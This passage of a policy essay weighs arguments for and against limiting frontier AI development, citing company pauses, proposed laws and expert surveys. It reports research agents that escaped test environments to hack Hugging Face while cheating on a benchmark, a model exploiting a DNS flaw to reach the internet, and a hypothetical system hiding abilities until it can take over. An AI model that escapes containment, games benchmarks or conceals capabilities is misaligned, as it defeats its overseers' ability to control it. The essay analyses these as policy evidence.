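The heads of rival companies responded quickly. Gibson reported that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to those who agreed, but Trent is sceptical of the whole campaign and thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. A company gives up little by agreeing that development should slow. It would give up more by admitting outside evaluators or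 accepting a common limit on the pace of development, and Musk and Altman committed to neither in the remarks Gibson reported.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more favourable, and wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

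On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set a "speed limit" on AI improving AI, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

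The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model. Six of the voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, far short of Amodei's aim in September of "an extra year or two" for safety research. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal version, would total 12 to 18 months, which could come close to that aim. These totals are upper estimates of the delay, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

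### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI went further than its rivals by stopping some work. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, in response to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, tried to break into them, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved. OpenAI did not make the pause depend on its competitors or ask them to join.

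Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

On 20 September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that models had exploited a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and that work resumed on 1 October after 11 days. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, after tightening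 security and barring internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI continually tests the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

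These measures make a model easier to contain and stop, but they are not evidence that it would behave well if it got out again. The September pause therefore ended when OpenAI had better containment, which is a lower standard than showing that it had corrected the behaviour.

### What is gained by waiting for evidence

An unconditional ban delays the benefits of AI whether or not the danger is real, whereas a conditional limit causes most of its delay only if evidence of danger appears. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that continued development would end in catastrophe, and that tests would detect the danger in time in nine out of ten such cases but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases without danger. The conditional limit would then take effect in 13.5 percent of all cases: 9 percent from correct alarms and 4.5 percent from false ones. In the other 86.5 percent, society would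 avoid the delay that a ban would cause.

The drawback is that in 1 percent of cases the danger is real and the tests miss it. If the tests detected only half of real dangers, that figure would be 5 percent. Russell, who suggests limiting extinction risk to about one in 100 million a year, would accept neither figure. Supporters of triggers can point to a large benefit, but how good the tradeoff is depends on how reliable the tests are.

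Continued development also gives safety researchers more capable systems to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

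Opponents of continued development can reply that if researchers can learn so much from current models, they could study them for years without anyone building more capable ones. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow existing models to remain in use. Defenders of triggers therefore have to argue that some problems appear only in stronger systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example, describing new kinds of failure that the company found when staff used a model trained for long-running tasks. A company that moves in small steps can find such problems while they are still minor, and each model it studies will closely resemble the next. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's argument that lessons from weak systems will not carry over to strong ones, because even a small increase in capability could make a takeover possible.

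### Companies write their own triggers

Critics object that a company can loosen a limit it has set for itself. The media scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal.

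The rules give companies room to weaken their limits. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it has promised to announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. So the limit may weaken just when competition is strongest. In August 2026, as its models approached the top threshold, OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the framework. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but this depends on the company's own judgement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers more assertion than argument for his optimism about building AI safely.

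Supporters can reply that rewriting a rule can also make it stricter. In the changes it described in August, OpenAI began to require evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. SB 53 makes quiet changes harder, because a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Embedded evaluators could report a company that ignored its own rules.

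None of this stops a company from openly adopting weaker rules. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a way to reduce the temptation. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers are told and pause related work too, resuming only when they meet safety thresholds. The company that finds the danger would then lose less ground to its rivals. The scheme could be voluntary or legally required, but only a legal requirement would prevent companies from leaving when pausing becomes expensive.

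OpenAI's two pauses are evidence that a company will stop work without a law requiring it, but only weak evidence that it would stop for long. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI decided when each one ended. A danger that took a year to fix would test its commitment much more, especially if competitors kept going.

### Tests may give no warning in time

A law would stop companies from deciding for themselves when limits are triggered, but it would not improve the tests. In practice, the warning has often come from an incident rather than a test. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment missed the new failures in its long-running model, and the company learned of them only when staff began to use it. In September, a model reached the internet about a month after OpenAI had described stronger barriers to prevent this. Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, although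 test evidence about Astra contributed to the first.

Defenders of triggers answer that the approach does not rely on a single test. Developers can set thresholds well below the dangerous level, give a new model to a few staff before many customers, monitor it in use, and keep the means to stop it quickly. This approach worked as intended in July, when OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, built new evaluations from the observed failures, and improved the model's alignment. A safety case adds protection because it requires a company to argue that its system is safe, not just report that no test went badly.

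This is a good answer for dangers that first appear in a mild form, because the company can notice a small failure, fix the cause and update its tests. It is a weaker answer to MIRI's worry about a system that bides its time, because the mild failures that should set off the trigger would never appear. A lower threshold would help only if the tests could measure abilities the system was hiding, and a 35-second shutdown would help only if a person or monitor noticed the problem while the system could still be shut down.

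## The case against limiting training and deployment

Supporters of a prohibition and supporters of triggers disagree about when limits should begin, but both would forbid some systems if the danger were great enough. Opponents of limits have different reasons for their position. Some think AI will never threaten human survival. Others accept that it might, but expect rivals to keep developing AI or fear what governments would do with the power to enforce limits. If experts came to agree that the risk is real, the first argument would fail, but the other two would be as strong as before.

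### The risk is speculative or remote

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. Unlike them, he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did what OpenAI had asked them to do, and that they got out because the company's closed test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable".

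In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun explained why he considers an AI takeover science fiction. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces existing knowledge. He thinks it understands the physical world too poorly to go much further without a new kind of system. He also expects progress to come gradually, field by field, so that no system could suddenly appear with the power to rule over people. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

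Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, criticises Hinton's reasoning in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes that researchers have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn would produce superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He blames the July hack on bad engineering, and says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

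LeCun and Jordan deny the first two steps of the argument for limits. Their dissent is evidence against the claim that experts agree, although only surveys can show how many colleagues share their doubts. They also give reasons to discount the worried experts' views. LeCun attributes much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that he says makes its followers in AI companies paranoid. This argument would fail if experts really did agree, because LeCun and Jordan would then have changed their minds, and anyone who still called the risk speculative would have no expert to cite.

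This argument has weak points. OpenAI strengthened its barriers after the July failure, but a research model still reached the internet in September. Better engineering might have prevented both failures, but OpenAI did not prevent either one. The fact that the agents were following instructions is not reassuring, because worried researchers fear systems that pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted. LeCun's comparison with jets could also support limits, because regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers.

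Some people closest to the work are also much less confident than he is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jordan thinks companies use such warnings to attract attention and protect themselves from criticism. LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Jordan's explanation.

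A milder version of the argument holds that the danger is real but distant. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* conceded that building a superintelligence before researchers make progress on alignment "seems to be extremely risky". But it recommended dealing with more urgent harms first, on the grounds that there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. About a year later, Amodei and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies warned that AI might speed up that research beyond people's ability to control the results. The recommendation relied on there being plenty of time, so it gets weaker as less time remains.

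The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots alike. She also says that scientists who talk about thinking machines exploit their audience's familiarity with science fiction. More agreement among AI researchers would not answer her objection to the term, because she doubts that they are talking about one thing. But her objection does not show that any particular system is safe, and a law could avoid the problem by defining its limits by computation or specific abilities.

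### Institutions slow AI's effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society and compare it to electricity and the internet, although they are often grouped with the sceptics. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to choose a product, train its staff and change its procedures, so the largest effects take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control throughout and to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

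In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and took rapid progress more seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. This assumption leads those critics to concentrate on slowing capabilities. Their main counterexample is medicine, where clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster.

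They instead propose a wide range of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is resilient whether a person or an AI system carried out the attack. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that policies restricting access to them will be enough. They also warn in the 2025 essay that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

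This is mainly an objection to the third step, that mitigation would leave too much of the risk in place, because it counts defences outside the AI companies as mitigation. It also casts doubt on the fourth and fifth steps. Whether the objection would still hold if experts agreed depends on what they agreed about. Better vaccines and faster detection would still be good defences if they agreed that AI could help terrorists spread a disease, but slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection if they agreed that a superintelligence could seize power from inside a laboratory.

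The July incident supports both sides. The agents escaped during OpenAI's internal testing, which shows that a model can do harm before it is deployed. But Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Hugging Face's defences worked better than OpenAI's oversight, but they faced agents that were trying to cheat on a benchmark. A more capable system trying to gain lasting power would be much harder to stop.

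I think a more basic weakness is that the 2025 essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

Someone can think that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still see a 10 percent chance that it won't be, and Scher and colleagues base their case on that 10 percent. Kapoor and colleagues have evidence that self-improvement is not imminent. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. That suggests there is time to build resilience, but they also call resilience the most neglected defence, so governments cannot yet count on it.

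### Existing rules are enough

On 2 September 2026, all G20 members endorsed AI guidelines that the United States had proposed at a summit in North Carolina. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the non-binding agreement as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI.

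One argument against limits is that regulators who know a field are best placed to judge new technology in it. A medical regulator understands what a diagnostic tool must do, and a bank supervisor understands lending. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) therefore ask governments to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to weigh the opportunity cost of delayed adoption. The principles do not call for avoiding new AI regulators, although The Star reports that they do. A White House official said before the summit that America would press for such a clause.

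This argument also denies the third step. However, sector rules mostly cover how people use a technology, and a model that escapes during training is not yet in use in any sector, so no medical or banking regulator has a reason to inspect the training run. Laws against hacking apply, but they punish people after the event, so they don't help with a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Under the principles, governments should focus new regulation on issues that existing law "cannot adequately address". The principles do not mention loss of control. If experts agreed that it was a serious risk, a government could treat it as a gap in existing law and write new rules consistent with the principles. The argument would then hold only for harms that sector regulators already handle.

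The Trump administration does not rely entirely on existing rules either. By early September it had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment, Curi reports. It was also debating a new body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

### Rivals would take the lead

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the Justice Department would keep watch instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

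Trump also compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Since climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing warming, agreement among AI experts would probably not persuade him. But the argument about rivals does not depend on his scepticism. It is an objection to the fourth step, that limits would lower the risk, because if one country stops alone, a rival may build the dangerous system instead. Experts could agree completely about the danger without knowing whether China would stop, so their agreement would not refute this argument.

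Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, the same collective action problem that keeps companies from stopping on their own. The best reply is that if nobody can control the first superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first, because it loses along with everyone else.

The strength of this reply depends on what the rival would do. Let *u* be the chance that nobody can control the first superintelligence, and *L* the loss if nobody can. Let *V* be what a country gains by being the first to build a superintelligence that people can control, and *W* what it loses if its rival builds one first.

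- If the rival would stop when America stops, America can choose between an outcome worth zero and a race worth (1 − *u*)*V* − *uL*. With *u* at 10 percent, stopping is better as long as *L* is more than nine times *V*. Human extinction easily meets that condition.
- If the rival would build the system anyway, America risks losing *uL* whether it races or not, so that term cancels out. Racing and winning is then better than standing aside by (1 − *u*)(*V* + *W*), which is positive unless control is certain to fail.

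The second result assumes that competition does not make an accident more likely. If racing leads both countries to skip safety work, *u* rises and America has a reason to hold back even if its rival is determined to continue. Still, the reply mainly supports seeking an agreement over stopping alone. Supporters of limits have largely drawn that conclusion. Sanders urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a ban, and his bill would require the government to pursue international agreements, Roll Call reports. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Such a deal would achieve little unless each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

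Trump offers little evidence that China would refuse. Jordan thinks the Chinese are "more measured" than Silicon Valley because their government cares more about systems that work and avoiding unrest, but this is only one observer's impression. Xi was in Washington on a state visit the same week, so the two governments at least had a chance to discuss it. Trump also says that America leads China "by a lot". If so, America could slow down for a while without falling behind, but Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which suggests the slowdown could not last long.

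### Limits concentrate power

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reported. A licensing regime could restrict it that way, because large companies can spread the cost of tests, audits and lawyers over far more revenue than small ones can. A regulator would also have good reason to refuse a licence for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall it after a mistake. This would probably leave a few large companies that depend on the government for permission. Jordan suspects that the companies calling for regulation would like "total control over how they are regulated".

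Enforcing a limit on training also gives governments more power, because they have to know who owns AI chips and what the owners are running. The lower the limit, the more people they have to monitor. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations. Eight leading AI chips from 2023, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that in 36 days, so monitoring would extend to university laboratories and small companies. Officials could use the same system to watch political opponents or favour friendly firms.

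These are mostly objections to the fifth step, that the reduction in risk outweighs the harm limits would do. In extreme cases they also affect the fourth, because a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here. Suppose limits cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 4 percent but add a 3 percent risk of permanent tyranny. The total risk then falls by three percentage points instead of six. Expert agreement about AI would not remove this problem, which arises from how governments and companies behave. Agreement could make it worse, because frightened people may give officials more power.

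A lack of limits can concentrate power too. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) argues that the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite". Scher and colleagues raise a more extreme version of this concern, warning that one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence.

The two objections also apply most strongly to different policies, so an opponent can't fairly press both at full strength against either one. Licensing favours the companies that get licences. A prohibition on superintelligence licenses no company to build it, but probably requires more surveillance, because the government must look for hidden projects everywhere.

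Zuckerberg's argument for wide access, his alternative to limits, depends on whether people could control the systems they received, though not on whether experts agree. If people could not control them, wide access would increase the number of people able to cause a disaster without spreading power.

### The split in the technology industry

Companies had taken sides before September. In May, Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk lobbied Trump against an order for voluntary vetting of new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open-weight models, arguing that they give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI,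 Google and Microsoft all signed Huang's letter, so the division was less clear than in Il Foglio's *New fronts and unexpected alliances* (2026), which put Nvidia and Meta on one side and OpenAI and Anthropic on the other.

The debate intensified in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in committing to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI also promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure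 safety on their own. Musk, who had lobbied against voluntary vetting in May, sided with Amodei.

Jordan dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "theater". Self-interest could explain much of the division on both sides. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to control, while Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit if the law made their rivals pay for precautions the two companies have already adopted, so none of these companies' positions is strong evidence of how dangerous AI is. The companies that favour slowing down also want to keep building, so their dispute with Meta is over conditional limits and the pace of development. Neither side supports the prohibition that Sanders proposed.

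## What AI experts agree on and whether it can justify limits

The argument for limits starts from the claims that experts agree the existential risk is serious and that their agreement is a good reason to believe it. Public statements and the remarks of well-known scientists show that some experts are worried, but they don't show how many.

The signature count for *Pacing the Frontier* shows that at least 1,171 employees of frontier companies were willing to sign it, but nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined. Organisers also usually word such statements so that people who disagree about much else can sign. Shengjia Zhao signed because he thinks AI will soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, whereas Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances about governance or the public interest. Famous early signatories make it easier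 for others to sign, so a thousand signatures may represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements.

Individual warnings are hard to generalise from because the most alarming ones get the most attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public shock in September at learning that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or far higher. That week Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years and Hinton said that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Both men know the field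 well, but it would be easy to find two alarmed experts even if most of the field were calm.

### What the surveys asked and found

The most cited survey is Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean, so it is accurate to report either that the average estimate was 16 percent or that half of those who answered said 5 percent or less.

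The wording of the question also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent, higher than for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what researchers believe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

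Low response rates are a further problem. Suppose 20 percent of researchers are seriously worried and are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about AI risk. They would then make up 43 percent of respondents. In an extreme example, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a version of Grace and colleagues' question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5 percent. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

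AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another wave of Grace's survey in 2024, with results to follow. A larger survey from that summer had a very different main result. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from about 4.3 percent of those invited.

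O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use, 10 percent for misuse and 9 percent for misinformation. Their conclusion that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology, reads too much into the question. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and is certain to flood elections with false news might well name the false news. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at another 4 percent, although loss of control is one of the main routes to extinction that worried researchers describe. Their result shows that existential risk is not what most AI researchers think of first, but it is little evidence of how likely they think it is.

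Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and no more than about ten worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements:

- 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
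- 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.
- 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 35 percent agreed that people can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly.

The first two figures add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them think both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, since a person may think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want somebody to work on it. Supporters and opponents of limits can therefore each cite the survey, and some of the same respondents, in their favour.

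### Risks that remain after mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on the third step of the argument, that mitigation would leave too much of the risk in place. The researchers consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the risks they knew about, looking five years ahead.

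The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe from five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
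| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with mitigation, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

These figures measure something much milder than the extinction to which Scher and colleagues assign a starting probability of 10 percent. A catastrophe in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent because of large financial losses and the chance of extinction at zero. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths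 produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

The risks also can't be added together, because one event could count under several categories. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them into a single figure for this reason.

The panel supports the claim that substantial risks would remain after mitigation, since the experts thought it would roughly halve the largest ones. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigation scenario vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a strict licensing law. They also didn't ask how likely a catastrophe would be if governments limited training or deployment, so the study can't show how much limits would reduce the risk. They say that a risk nobody can mitigate might call for a different response, such as a moratorium on frontier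 development, but that their data can't settle whether any of these risks fits that description.

The panel probably leans towards worry, because some members nominated themselves and each rated only the risks in their own area, which people tend to be most concerned about. The experts also disagreed a lot, most sharply over how likely a catastrophe is, and the averages don't show this.

### Where the agreement ends

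Experts come closest to agreeing that the risks deserve attention. The evidence from Field's survey includes both the 77 percent figure and the finding that only 17 percent of respondents thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Grace and colleagues found broad support for giving research on AI's risks a higher priority. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

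Experts do not agree on the probability of extinction. Field quotes estimates from below 1 percent, by LeCun, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Most researchers fall between the two, but even the middle of the range is wide enough to matter for policy. A government that would make enormous sacrifices to remove a 16 percent chance of extinction might reasonably make only much smaller ones to remove a half-percent chance.

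Agreement on policy is harder to judge, because few surveys have asked about specific limits. Field asked when people should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. He found little consensus within or between professional groups. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Grace and colleagues also found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

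Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This fits with the change in tone at the companies during 2026. But "slowing or stopping" covers both Amodei's plan, which rejects a pause, and MIRI's, which would halt development for decades, so the survey doesn't show that most researchers support either plan.

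Experts asked to compare measures have favoured forms of mitigation. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI Models* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures. The three favourites were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. An expert can think an audit is useful but not enough.

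*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in America and China on which risks matter and how best to deal with each. Although its authors are interested in making such agreements work, they expect the survey would currently produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". They think views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

Views on policy also depend on beliefs unrelated to the danger. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour developing AI quickly. For someone who believes nobody can stop a technology, the case for limits fails at the fourth step, however large the risk.

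AI researchers have no special knowledge of how governments and rival states would respond to limits. Diplomats and arms control specialists know more. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, more than 80 percent expected fragmented governance of AI, and only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep up with its development. These experts seem pessimistic about governments' ability to manage AI by any means, which is a problem for both mitigation and limits.

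### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts can be very strong evidence if they judge independently and know enough to do better than chance. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and decide independently. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If a hundred of them copy the first, all 101 will agree, but they will be right only 60 percent of the time. And if they decide independently but each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. A record of accurate predictions is the best evidence that experts know enough to do better than chance.

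AI researchers are only partly independent. They read the same few books and essays on existential risk, and many of those who worry most have worked together or belong to the same social circles. Their employers' interests can bias them in either direction, as the disputes of 2026 showed. Some warnings carry more weight because the people who gave them gave something up to do so. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. The Delphi panel's experts answered independently in the first round but not afterwards, because the method lets them learn from one another. This helps correct misunderstandings, but it also means that later agreement doesn't amount to 272 independent confirmations.

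Expertise is a harder condition to assess. Someone who can train a language model well doesn't necessarily know whether it could take over a power grid, or how an army would react. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

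Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The causation could as plausibly run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. His own experiment is slight evidence against his explanation. He gave respondents one of four short texts, three of which argued that advanced technology is dangerous, and found no significant change in their views. The evidence is only slight because a short text is a weak test and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

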